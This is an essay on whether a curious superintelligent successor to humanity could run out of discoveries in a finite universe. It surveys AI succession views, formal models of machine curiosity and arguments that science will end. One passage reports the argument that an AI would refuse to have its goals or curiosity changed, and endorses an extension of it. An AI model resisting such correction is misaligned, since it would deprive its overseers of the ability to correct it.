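# Whether a finite universe could exhaust the curiosity of a superintelligent agent

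## The question, and four ways discovery could end

A superintelligent agent is a system that pursues goals and far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. If such an agent enjoyed learning, it might keep learning for as long as it existed, or it might eventually learn everything it cared to know. Which is more likely depends partly on physics, which limits the energy and memory available to any mind, and partly on whether mathematics and invention can supply endless worthwhile problems.

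### The succession debate

The question matters most to people who think about AI succession, the prospect that AI systems will replace humanity and run the future. Some of them welcome it. Their ideas have gradually gained momentum, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described an invite-only symposium on how to create a "Worthy Successor". Dan Faggella, founder of the firm Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, has written about such a successor, which TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes as an entity more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and therefore of greater moral value. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suspects that views like this spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI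 risk. That may be so, but the views could still be right, so it is worth asking what their defenders expect the successors to be like.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by trial and reward), gave a four-step version of the case in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things gain resources and power over time. Sutton concluded that succession, to AIs or to augmented humans, is inevitable. He also thinks people should be proud of it, because it takes the universe from things that only copy themselves to designed things that can design others. Patel accepted the four steps but was not reassured. He answered that kinship with our successors is little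 reason for comfort, since a future generation of humans could be Nazis.

The blogger Scott Alexander had already tried to describe acceptable successors to humanity in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He starts with a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. He then describes two possible futures. The first could win him over to Page's side. In it, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make their own art and discuss scientific and philosophical questions that no human could follow. In the second, which could win him over to Musk's, a paperclip maximiser (a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible) kills everyone and investigates only what helps it make paperclips. Alexander would be more willing to hand over the future if the successors were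 conscious, were distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, kept up art, science, philosophy and curiosity, and did not take humanity's place by force. He doubts that such AIs will appear by default.

*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) sets out a case for handing over to AIs that also appeals to science and art. If AIs can produce new mathematics, science, music and art better than people can, standing in their way may look like parochial selfishness. Such hopes are for discovery and creation that continue. A successor that lasted a trillion years and made its last discovery within the first million would spend 99.9999 percent of its existence with nothing left to find. One might still value that future for the knowledge it preserved or the happiness of whoever lived in it, but hardly for its discoveries.

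### Supposing that the successor is curious

Alexander noticed that any goal requires some science, since even a paperclip maximiser has to study physics to build better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the point much further in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence. Humans investigate things because they enjoy it, but a different mind could do the same work by estimating the value of information, or how useful a new fact is likely to be. It could even learn from past cases that investigating odd things for no particular reason is sometimes useful, and set aside time to do so without any delight in the results.

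Their example is an AI that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake and cannot calculate the recipe in advance. It might spend its first million years, and the resources of one galaxy, trying every plausible kind, until the expected gain from another trial was infinitesimal. Then it would turn the rest of its billion galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. By the AI's own standards nothing would have gone wrong, because it experimented only to find a better cheesecake, and further trials were no longer worth the time and resources.

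Endless discovery poses little puzzle for an agent that values knowledge only for its usefulness, because the agent stops when further knowledge is no longer useful. The question is harder for an agent that values learning for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an agent unlikely, but they allow that training might turn some useful strategies into things an AI wants for their own sake, as evolution did with humans. People might also build curiosity in on purpose. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) proposes a programme for turning curiosity into an objective that a machine can compute. Suppose humanity gives way to an AI civilisation that values learning or novelty for its own sake. Could its curiosity last?

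### Four endings

Discovery could end, or dwindle, in four ways that are easy to run together.

- Exhaustion: no question remains that the agent could answer and would care to answer. A player who cares only about noughts and crosses, and has worked out how best play turns out from each of its 5,478 positions, has finished.
- Running down: questions remain, but the energy, memory or time needed to pursue them is gone. A civilisation around the last star runs out of fuel halfway through a proof.
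- Diminishing returns: discovery continues, but each new finding costs more or matters less than earlier ones. A laboratory adds one decimal place to a constant of nature every century, and each place costs twice as much as the last.
- Loss of the drive: questions and resources remain, and the agent no longer cares. An AI decides that its curiosity is wasteful and edits it out.

We can tell these endings apart by what would restart discovery. More fuel would be enough for the civilisation around the last star. It wouldn't help the noughts-and-crosses player, who needs a new game or new tastes, and the AI without curiosity would ignore both the fuel and the game. An agent is exhausted only if it has answered every question it cared about while it still had the means to carry on. Without that last condition, every case of running down would also count as exhaustion, because an agent with no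 energy left cannot answer anything.

Diminishing returns would not necessarily end discovery. Even if each finding matters less than the one before, their total importance can grow without limit, depending on how quickly the importance of each finding falls. If each finding matters half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the importance of the first, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2. But if the second finding matters half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly. It takes 12,367 findings to pass ten times the importance of the first.

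Discovery is limited more severely if each finding takes more energy than the last, at least when the total supply is fixed. Discovery then stops when too little energy is left for the next finding, and a much larger supply barely delays this. If the first finding takes one unit of energy and each later one takes twice as much as the one before, a trillion units are enough for 39 findings, and a thousand times as much energy is enough for 49.

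Unless something reverses them, exhaustion, running down and loss of the drive all lead to stasis, a lasting condition in which nobody learns or makes anything new of importance. Diminishing returns lead to stasis only if the importance of new findings falls far enough.

### Bits, hypotheses, entropy and computation

Arguments about these endings draw on a small stock of ideas from information theory and computer science.

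A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from 2^20, or about a million. Likewise, a memory of n bits can be in at most 2^n different states.

A hypothesis is a possible account of how things are, definite enough to give each possible observation a probability. For example, a coin might be either fair or two-headed, with an even chance of each. If it comes up heads ten times in a row, the odds become 1,024 to 1 that it has two heads, because the "fair" hypothesis gave that run a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the "two-headed" hypothesis gave it a probability of 1.

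Entropy measures how much uncertainty is left. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. The coin starts with an entropy of exactly 1 bit, and after ten heads about 0.01 bits remain. On average, all further throws combined can remove only that last hundredth of a bit. The coin is a small example of exhaustion. A question with a fixed list of possible answers offers a limited amount to learn, so anyone who wants to learn more has to find another question.

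Physicists use "entropy" for a closely related quantity. Knowing the temperature and volume of a box of gas leaves much about the exact arrangement of its particles unknown. The gas's physical entropy is, up to a constant factor, the number of extra bits needed to specify that arrangement. The entropy of an isolated system practically never falls. Engines, brains and computers all depend on differences, such as that between a hot place and a cold one, and their work evens those differences out. Once entropy reaches its maximum, the system still has all its energy, but none of it is usable.

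A computation is a step-by-step transformation of symbols under a fixed rule. A pupil doing long division performs one, as does a computer chip. Every computation requires physical memory and time, which is how physics limits thought. A computation's length is hard to predict from the length of its rule. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a couple of pages but allow about 10^44 positions (a one followed by 44 zeros).

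### Three senses of "finite universe"

Someone who says that the universe is finite, and so must one day run out of surprises, could mean any of three things. The first is that only finitely many distinguishable states are within the agent's reach, where a state is one complete way for things to be. The second is that usable energy and time are limited. The third is that the laws of nature are short enough to write down.

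None of these senses of finiteness entails another. Three toy worlds show this, each finite in two of the senses but not the third.

A frictionless clock with a single hand and twelve positions would tick forever without fuel, yet it has only twelve states and a very short law ("move on one hour").

A world could consist of 300 switches and a battery that runs out after a million steps. Each setting of the switches leads to some other setting without any pattern, so the only complete statement of the world's law is a table with an entry for every setting. The table would need about 2 × 10^90 entries, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Nobody will ever write down this world's law, even though the world has finitely many states and a limited supply of energy.

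The remaining case is a billiard ball that obeys Newton's laws, in a box that will fall apart tomorrow. Its energy and time are limited, and its laws can be written in a few lines. But in Newton's physics two positions can differ by any amount, however small, so the ball has infinitely many possible states.

An argument that moves from one sense of "finite" to another therefore needs a further premise. Quantum theory supplies an important one for physical states. It implies that a bounded region with bounded energy has only finitely many distinguishable states, which rules out the billiard ball as Newton conceived it. No comparable principle guarantees that the laws of nature are short. Physicists have succeeded with short equations, which is decent evidence that the laws are short, but that evidence comes from past success rather than from a general principle.

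None of the three senses guarantees exhaustion by itself, either. The clock comes closest, because a closed system with finitely many states and a fixed rule must repeat itself, and anyone living inside it would eventually have the same thoughts again. But they could repeat their thoughts without ever having answered every question. For example, a clock with twelve positions cannot record the answer to a question with thirteen possible answers.

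### Which arguments bear on which ending

Perhaps the most familiar argument that discovery could end is that someone will one day write down a final theory, a complete and correct statement of the fundamental laws of physics. The argument depends on the laws being short, and it supports exhaustion only within fundamental physics. Knowing the laws would still leave their consequences to explore, just as a chess player who knows the rules still has much to learn about the game.

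Arguments from physical limits on energy, time and memory bear on running down. One such limit is the cosmological horizon, the distance beyond which nothing can ever reach or affect an observer in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating. These limits don't settle whether any questions would remain, since a civilisation could run out of usable energy with its best problems unsolved. Evidence that research grows more expensive as a field matures supports only diminishing returns.

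On the other side, if mathematics is inexhaustible and the successor cares about mathematics, exhaustion cannot be total. Discovery could still end by running down, because an endless supply of theorems does not provide the energy needed to work on them. The same is true of the claim that agents can keep creating new problems in areas such as games, art and technology. That claim may also answer the worry about diminishing returns, provided that the new problems are as interesting as the old ones.

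Predicting endless discovery therefore carries a heavier burden of proof than predicting an end to it. Exhaustion, running down or loss of the drive would each be enough to end discovery, so anyone who predicts endless discovery has to rule out all three. They also have to show that returns will not fall so low that the discoveries stop mattering.

Whether an agent loses its curiosity depends more on how it is made than on the size of the universe, and a successor that starts out curious could still lose the drive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well swap it for a more efficient calculation. But they also argue that an AI that wanted only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes would refuse to become a seeker of happiness, because it would judge the change by its current goals, and the change would mean fewer cubes. By the same logic, an agent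 that truly valued learning for its own sake would refuse to have its curiosity removed. The agent at risk is one whose curiosity is an impulse it does not endorse, or one that values other goals more when energy runs short.

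## What curiosity is, and which kinds can be used up

Even if a successor values learning for its own sake and refuses to let anyone remove that value, how long its curiosity lasts depends on what it enjoys about learning. One curious person wants to know how the world works, while others like surprises, finding order in a mess of facts, or solving puzzles. They might behave alike for years. Researchers have turned each of these tastes into a quantity that an agent could try to maximise, and agents maximising different ones would behave differently in the very long run. In a finite world, the desire to know how the world works and the pleasure of finding order both run out, under assumptions that are mild but not trivial. The taste for surprises lasts as long as the world contains noise, and an ideal reasoner could not have the love of puzzles at all.

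### Finding out which law is true

The first drive is for information gain, which is how much an observation changes an agent's probabilities over hypotheses, measured in bits. The statistician Dennis Lindley used it in 1956 to measure how much an experiment can be expected to teach, and by 1995 researchers were rewarding artificial agents for it. It later became central to work on knowledge-seeking agents, which are theoretical machines designed only to learn. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes the original knowledge-seeking agent as needing no teacher, because its only goal is to explore its whole world in the best possible way.

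Imagine an agent with a list of possible laws. It gives law ν the probability w(ν) before an observation and w′(ν) afterwards. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, define the information it has gained as

IG = Σ w′(ν) log [w′(ν) / w(ν)],

where the sum runs over all the laws on the list, and logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. If the observation changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the gain is zero. If it rules out half of a set of equally likely laws, the probability of each survivor doubles, and the gain is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

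The total gain an agent can expect over its existence cannot exceed the entropy of its prior (the probabilities it starts with). Cohen and colleagues prove this in an appendix, as a step toward another result.

1. Before an observation, the agent doesn't know which law is true, so it has to average over them. By Bayes' rule, its expected gain comes to this: pick a law at random using the agent's current probabilities, let that law produce the observation, and take the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of that same law changes.
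2. Over many observations these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. All the intermediate probabilities cancel, which leaves the logarithm of the law's final probability divided by its initial one.
3. No probability can exceed 1. A law that starts at w(ν) can therefore contribute at most log [1/w(ν)].
4. Averaging this over all the laws gives Σ w(ν) log [1/w(ν)], which is the entropy of the prior.

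*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that when the starting entropy is finite, the information an agent can expect to have learned equals the starting entropy minus the entropy that remains.

Suppose an agent is trying to find out which of 1,024 equally likely laws is true. The entropy is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. If the agent can always find an experiment that rules out half of the remaining laws, it learns 1 bit at a time and has nothing left to learn after ten experiments. If it instead tests the laws one at a time, it can expect only about 0.011 bits from its first test and will need about 512 tests on average. It then takes longer to run out of things to learn, but it still learns only 10 bits in total.

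A longer list of possible worlds doesn't always give an agent more to learn, either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that either never rings or rings once, after an unknown delay. The agent thinks it equally likely that the alarm will ring and that it won't, and it considers each possible delay half as likely as the one before. There are infinitely many possible worlds, but the entropy of the agent's beliefs is exactly 2 bits. An agent that only listens can expect to learn both bits in the long run.

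The listener never becomes certain, though. After ten silent ticks it still gives a 1 in 1,025 chance to a later alarm, and after twenty the chance is about one in a million. Strictly speaking, the question stays open forever, but what remains to be learned from it is a small and shrinking fraction of a bit.

### An agent whose curiosity fades

Cohen and colleagues used the bound to build an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq mostly pursues rewards, but it sometimes explores to learn. It considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to yield as much information as possible. The probability that it takes the next step of an expedition m steps long is proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, but is capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)) so that the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Since there is only a finite amount to learn,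 the expected yield of every expedition tends to zero, and so does the probability that Inq explores.

Inq's designers count this as a success, because by the time its curiosity fades, Inq can predict the results of any course of action, over any fixed stretch of time, about as well as anyone could. Its rewards then approach the best available in any environment that follows a computable probability rule, provided that Inq doesn't grow ever more farsighted as it ages. But a civilisation that valued exploration above all for its own sake would regard the same theorem as bad news.

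Exploration might also end more abruptly. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), by the same three authors, shows that any agent with a guarantee like Inq's has to keep trying everything, including things that could destroy it. Unless the world offers some route to near-perfect rewards forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either perish or become unable to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself.

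The fading of Inq's curiosity depends on a technical choice of prior. The usual prior gives each environment a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Simpler environments therefore start out more probable. Cohen and colleagues instead use 2^(−K(1+ε)), where ε can be any positive number, however small, and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. They say this gives the prior a finite entropy, "which facilitates analysis".

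With ε set to zero, the entropy is infinite, as a simplicity prior over the whole numbers shows. Up to a constant factor, that prior falls off no faster than any probability distribution a program can compute. One such distribution gives the number n a probability proportional to 1/(n (log n)²), and its entropy is already infinite. So for Inq, the theorem that this sort of curiosity must run out depends on an exponent that its designers adjusted for convenience.

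An agent with the unadjusted prior might well expect to be curious forever, since its expected gain over an infinite life can be infinite and the bound no longer rules this out. But its actual gain is finite if the true law is deterministic and the agent gave it some positive probability w at the start. Each observation rules out the laws it contradicts, and the agent's gains add up to at most log₂(1/w) bits. The same holds for every other deterministic law on the list. The agent's expectation is infinite only because the list includes ever more complicated laws, which are improbable but hold so much information that their contributions to the expectation have no finite sum.

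In a deterministic world, an agent could keep learning without slowing down only if it started by assigning zero probability to the exact truth. That can happen if the world contains infinitely many independent facts, each as likely to be true as false. An agent that checked one fact a day would gain 1 bit a day forever, but it would need ever more memory, and a world with finitely many states cannot contain infinitely many independent facts.

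A finite number of states can be enough to make the entropy finite. Suppose an agent knows that its world has N states and a fixed rule that maps each state to the next. There are N^N such rules, so its uncertainty about the rule is at most N log₂ N bits. For the world of 300 switches described earlier, that is about 6 × 10^92 bits. Exhaustion is guaranteed there in principle, but the agent would not reach it. Each step reveals at most 300 bits and the battery lasts for a million steps, so the agent would learn at most 300 million bits.

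Another assumption is that the agent measures learning by information gain. Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with a drive that rewards the total movement in an agent's probabilities, counting every rise and fall. In their example, sixteen equally likely worlds differ in four unknown bits. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. The first option scores 1.875 by the movement measure and the second scores 3, so the agent prefers the option that teaches it less. Given weak enough experiments, such an agent could investigate a single yes-or-no question forever, and its total score would grow without limit. Curiosity would then be very easy to satisfy in a finite universe, which is a good reason to distrust the measure.

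### Surprise, and the television that never repeats itself

A second drive is for surprise itself. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, distinguish the information-seeking agent from an entropy-seeking one, which chooses actions that make its predictions about what it will see as uncertain as possible. Orseau's original agent was entropy-seeking.

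The difference lies in how much of the surprise comes from noise:

expected surprise = expected information gain + noise.

Noise here means the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the law. Someone who tosses a coin they know is fair gets 1 bit of surprise from each toss but learns nothing about the coin. In a world without chance the noise term is zero, so the two drives coincide and run out together. If the world contains even one fair coin, an entropy-seeker can keep finding surprises indefinitely.

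An agent that rewards itself for failed predictions will keep watching a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the next frame. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) reproduced the effect in small simulated grid worlds. In an experiment called "Hooked on noise", two kinds of entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring, while an information-seeking agent explored the grid as usual.

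The alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues shows that even a perfect planner makes this mistake. At the start, their agent must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns straight away whether the alarm will ever ring. Play mode leaves that question unanswered but turns on a display of random digits and colours, which follow a rule the agent already knows. An agent that wants surprise chooses the display, however much it discounts the future, and loses its only chance of a prompt answer. The mistake comes from what the agent wants, not from a failure of learning or planning.

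The solution is to reward information gain instead. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed an agent that does this and does not treat noise as information. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the field's wider shift as one from what surprises the agent to "what the agent is coming to understand".

Even a universe with deterministic laws could contain noisy televisions for a mind with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that stretch a secret key into a long string of digits. Cryptographers believe that, for some of these programs, no observer without the key could tell the digits from real coin tosses in any reasonable time. A deterministic universe could be full of such programs, and a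 bounded agent would find their output endlessly surprising.

The drive for surprise need never run out while there is energy to power a television showing static. But an entropy-seeking civilisation could spend a trillion years in stasis, watching static with its curiosity fully satisfied and learning nothing important.

### Shorter descriptions of the past

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a curiosity drive that gives no reward for noise. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes an agent that stores everything it observes and looks for shorter ways to describe it. The agent rewards itself in proportion to the number of bits each new description saves, a quantity called compression progress. For example, Newton's law of gravity replaces long tables of how apples and other things fall with a few lines of mathematics. Einstein's theory then saved further bits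 by accounting for observations that Newton's had left unexplained.

An agent with this drive would soon leave a dark room, because it can already describe an unchanging black view in a few words. It would also get bored with static, which nobody can compress. It stays interested in data with a pattern it hasn't found yet.

The drive has a definite limit for any fixed body of data. If the raw data take up n bits and the shortest program that prints them is K bits long, the agent can save at most n − K bits. The first million binary digits of π take up a million bits, but a program of perhaps a few thousand bits can print them all. An agent that found such a program would save more than 99 percent of the original length and have almost nothing more to gain from the digits. With a record of a million coin tosses, it would have almost nothing to gain even at the start. By the counting argument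 that Finzi and colleagues set out, the chance that any program could shorten such a record by 20 bits or more is less than one in a million.

New data can revive the drive. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, distinguish three things that can happen when an agent adds a new object to its store. The object may be random and just take up space. It may have a pattern of its own. Or the object and the older data may help compress each other, as when the moon's positions in a new table turn out to follow the same law as falling apples. They consider this last case the most interesting.

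But new data can revive the drive only finitely often if everything the agent observes follows from one deterministic law that a program can compute. If the shortest such program is K bits long, fewer than 2^(K+1) programs are no longer than that, and each wrong one will eventually predict something that doesn't happen. An ideal compressor would therefore change its best explanation a finite number of times, arrive at a correct one, and never save another bit, however long the universe lasted. The number of possible changes may still be astronomical, since even a 300-bit law has about 4 × 10^90 competing programs. Adding noise to such a world would lengthen the data without giving the agent anything to compress.

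No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given set of data, so a real agent might exhaust its data without being able to tell. A shorter description may exist, but no computable function of its length bounds the time needed to find it.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber work out how likely an agent should think it is that it has more to discover. Their agent tries more and more complex models of its data and sometimes finds one that shortens the description. They prove that the chance of another such breakthrough depends mostly on how much more complex the models have become since the last one. Each time the agent extends its search by one bit of complexity and finds nothing, the chance that any breakthrough remains roughly halves. The number and size of earlier breakthroughs make little difference. Experiments on three simple systems, each able in principle to run any program,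 showed the same trend.

How many bits a late breakthrough would save depends on where the agent thinks its data come from. Suppose that its best description of the data is 1,000 bits long and that it has tried every model up to 200 bits. If the data are like random typing, one more breakthrough would save only about 2 bits. If they are the output of a randomly typed program, it would save about 400. Under both assumptions the chance of a breakthrough falls off in the same exponential way, so a long search without one is decent evidence that little remains to be found. An agent that believes its data are more likely to come from fast programs should expect almost no further progress.

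### Curiosity about what follows from what one knows

The three drives described so far concern facts about the world. But much human curiosity is about what follows from things people already know, such as whether the rules of chess allow White to force a win. Settling that takes thought but no further observation.

An agent that follows the laws of probability exactly cannot have this curiosity. Those laws require it to give every logical truth a probability of 1, a feature of ideal reasoners that philosophers call logical omniscience. A theorem holds under every hypothesis the agent considers, so learning it cannot make one hypothesis more probable relative to another, and the information gain is zero. Inq is an ideal reasoner of this kind, and it would never go on an expedition to prove a theorem because it is already certain of every theorem. It can be certain of them all only because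 it is not computable, which means no physical machine could be Inq.

Finzi and colleagues argue that traditional information theory is wrong on the same point. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play board games, started with the rules of each game and a simple learning procedure. It learned to play better than any human without studying human games. By the standard measures it learned almost nothing, because everything it worked out was already implicit in a short program. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure called epiplexity, roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

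One kind of curiosity depends on being unable to work everything out at once. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, illustrates this. An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rule forward. A weaker observer lacks the computing power to do that, and does better by learning about the objects that emerge on the grid, such as the small moving patterns called gliders. The weaker observer therefore has more to learn, even though the rule is the same.

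*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, gives the best-developed account of how such a limited reasoner should hold beliefs. It describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 percent. Every day a slow but reliable process proves a few more theorems, and traders buy and sell in response. The paper counts the prices as good enough if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It also proves that an algorithm can set prices that meet this standard.

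Such a market learns in two ways. If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, their prices rise towards a dollar about as fast as the program lists them, even if the proofs would take far longer. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in which statements of a series are true, the prices settle at the fraction that are true. For example, a share in the statement that some very distant digit of π is a 7 should cost about 10 cents until someone computes the digit.

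The market takes the theorems in whatever order they arrive, so it isn't curious. But one could build a curious agent on top of it that chose what to work on next by how far it expected the prices to move. Would that agent ever finish?

It would finish any single question, because the price of every statement eventually settles, but it would never finish all of them. Suppose that on some day every theorem of arithmetic were priced above 50 cents and every other statement below. Anyone could then tell whether a statement was a theorem by computing its price on that day. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement of arithmetic. So on every day, some statement is still priced on the wrong side of 50 cents.

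Among the four drives, this is the only result in which a supply of real truths provably never runs out. It has two weaknesses. First, the algorithm that sets the prices runs forever and needs more and more memory, which a finite universe can't provide. Second, many of the endless truths may be noise. Each distant digit of π carries about 3.3 bits of surprise for a reasoner that hasn't computed it, and there are always more digits. An agent that wanted only logical surprise could compute them forever without understanding π any better.

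### What the proofs take for granted

In this table, exhaustion means that the expected reward for further enquiry falls to zero or arbitrarily close to it. This has been proved for two of the drives.

| Drive | Does it run out? | What the result needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Yes | A fixed list of hypotheses that includes the truth, a prior with finite entropy, and perfect memory |
| Surprise | Not while there is noise | Real chance, or patterns too hard for the agent to detect |
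| Compression progress | Yes | A fixed body of data, or a deterministic computable law behind all of it, and an ideal compressor |
| Logical curiosity | Never completely | A reasoner that isn't logically omniscient, with unlimited time and memory |

The fixed list seems to be the assumption in the first row least likely to hold. Inq can have one because its list includes every computable environment from the start. People have never had such a list. No physicist in 1850 assigned quantum mechanics any probability, even a low one, because nobody had thought of it. When somebody did, physicists had more possibilities to consider and became more uncertain. A mind that can still think of new hypotheses can add to its own supply of questions, so the entropy of its current list doesn't limit how much it will learn later.

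Finite memory limits this escape but does not rule it out. If an agent can only write down hypotheses of up to n bits, it can consider fewer than 2^(n+1) of them, and its uncertainty at any one time is below n + 1 bits. It can resolve more uncertainty than that over its lifetime only by forgetting. An agent that wiped its memory of the 1,024 laws could gain the same 10 bits again, as often as it liked, and enjoy them just as much each time.

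## The argument that science will be finished

An agent that wants to know which laws are true can satisfy that wish only once. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange remarked that a system of the world can be established only once. *A golden age of science is coming* (Smith, 2026) quotes this remark as the root of modern worries that science is ending.

1. The fundamental laws of nature are finite in number and knowable.
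2. A capable enough inquirer will find them.
3. Whatever remains after that is detail or application.
4. So fundamental discovery will end.

The first two premises are enough to show that the search for laws will end. The third rules out the possibility that an agent could complete physics and still have equally important discoveries left to make.

### Stent and Horgan

Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, made an early version of this argument in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent had taken part in the rise of molecular genetics and thought its exciting years were over. According to a 1970 review by the Caltech scientists Dickerson and Delbrück, he believed that chemistry and biology had no deep problems left, or soon would have none. He thought physics and mathematics were open-ended, but that experiments in physics were becoming too expensive, that it was less and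 less clear what physicists were trying to find out, and that mathematics was perhaps too hard for human brains. Stent also expected people to lose interest in science as results became more abstract and as prosperity removed the hunger, cold and disease that had made research so useful.

In Stent's account, only chemistry and biology would be exhausted. Physics would wind down, and the public would lose its drive. Dickerson complained that Stent had it both ways, with biology ending because its subject is finite and physics because its subject is infinite. That seems a little unfair, since fields can end for different reasons. Dickerson's better objection concerns the first farmers. They domesticated wheat, beans, dogs, sheep and cows fairly quickly, then added few new species for thousands of years. A farmer who measured progress by the number of species domesticated would have concluded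 that it had stopped, and would have missed metalworking, writing and cities. Stent may have been right that his own field was nearly finished, but that gave him little evidence about what new fields would emerge.

The science journalist John Horgan gave the argument its best-known form in *The End of Science* (1996). Horgan (1997) summarized it in *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, writing that the greatest barrier to further progress in pure science is its past success. Researchers already have a map of reality from quarks to galaxies and a history from the big bang to the present. Horgan thinks both are essentially true, so he expects later scientists to fill them in rather than replace them. He considers a theory more fundamental the more widely it applies in space and time, and doubts that anyone will find another as fundamental as quantum mechanics.

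Horgan accepts that answers raise new questions, but he argues that most of the ones we can answer concern details, such as when our ancestors began to walk upright. He thinks we cannot answer the profound ones, such as why the big bang happened. Scientists who insist on pursuing these profound questions end up doing what he calls ironic science, which offers interesting opinions but never converges on the truth. His main example is string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings.

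Horgan thinks that inquirers have already found most of the great truths within their reach and that the remaining mysteries will stay mysteries, so he does not expect a final theory. In *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?* (2015), he looked back at the book's first two decades and retracted nothing, though he thought the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating had come closest to refuting him. In his latest restatement, *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science* (2026), he complains of hype, unreliable papers and funders who want only profit and power, and concludes that the original book "wasn't gloomy enough".

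Much of this argument concerns humans. *Seven Limits of Knowledge* (Horgan, 2026) lists obstacles that include brains that evolved for passing on genes and a public that doesn't care about useless knowledge. A curious successor would have a better brain and would care about such knowledge. It would still face only the physical limits and the possibility that little is left to find.

### Whether the laws come to an end

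Physicists found that atoms contain nuclei, nuclei contain protons and neutrons, and these contain quarks. The series may never stop. The physicist David Bohm suggested in *Causality and Chance in Modern Physics* (1957) that nature has infinitely many levels, each with laws that hold only approximately. In such a world, no theory would be final, and an inquirer could discover new fundamental physics forever.

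One difficulty arises if the part of the universe an agent can reach has finitely many states and a fixed rule, like the world of 300 switches. A finite table could then list everything that ever happens there, and endless levels could make no further difference to what happens.

The other difficulty is that smaller things take more energy to see. Current theory predicts that at about 10^-35 metres, 10^20 times smaller than a proton, the energy needed would collapse into a black hole and hide whatever was there. Adding energy would only make the black hole bigger. Nobody has tested the theory at such distances, so it may be wrong there. If it is right, experiments would eventually stop revealing smaller levels of nature, even if those levels go on forever.

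The physicist Freeman Dyson reached a conclusion similar to Bohm's by a different route. Scientific American's *The Beginning of The Ends of Science* reports that he thought physics was almost certainly as inexhaustible as mathematics. None of this establishes that the number of laws is finite, but it does suggest that an agent could test only a finite number of them, which is what the argument requires.

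### Blocked inquiry

The second premise assumes that a clever enough inquirer could collect the evidence. Inquiry is blocked when someone wants to know the answer to a question but no experiment within reach could settle it, and greater intelligence doesn't provide the missing evidence. Horgan's example is string theory, which he says would take a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around to test directly.

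But humans' successors may be able to do what humans cannot. In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, a review of a book that predicts endless progress, Horgan (2025) blames the stall in physics partly on taxpayers who won't pay for larger accelerators. A civilisation with the resources of a galaxy would have far more to build with. Its accelerator would have to be straight, because particles travelling round a ring at such energies would radiate the energy away. With accelerating fields of about 30 million volts per metre, which engineers can already produce, the machine would be roughly 40,000 light years long, less than half the width of the Milky Way. Building it and getting the beams to collide might still prove impossible, but the length alone doesn't rule it out.

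More money would not remove other obstacles. Horgan mentions the question of how probable our universe was, which nobody can answer with statistics because there is only one universe to count. Events before the big bang, if there were any, may have left no traces. But predictions that a question will never be answered can be wrong. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, chemists were identifying elements in stars from dark lines in the spectrum of their light.

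Inquiry blocked by a lack of energy is a form of running down. If inquiry is blocked because the evidence no longer exists, the agent could exhaust its curiosity without completing physics.

An agent that found the final theory might also never be sure that it had, just as someone waiting for an alarm that never rings can't be sure that it won't ring later.

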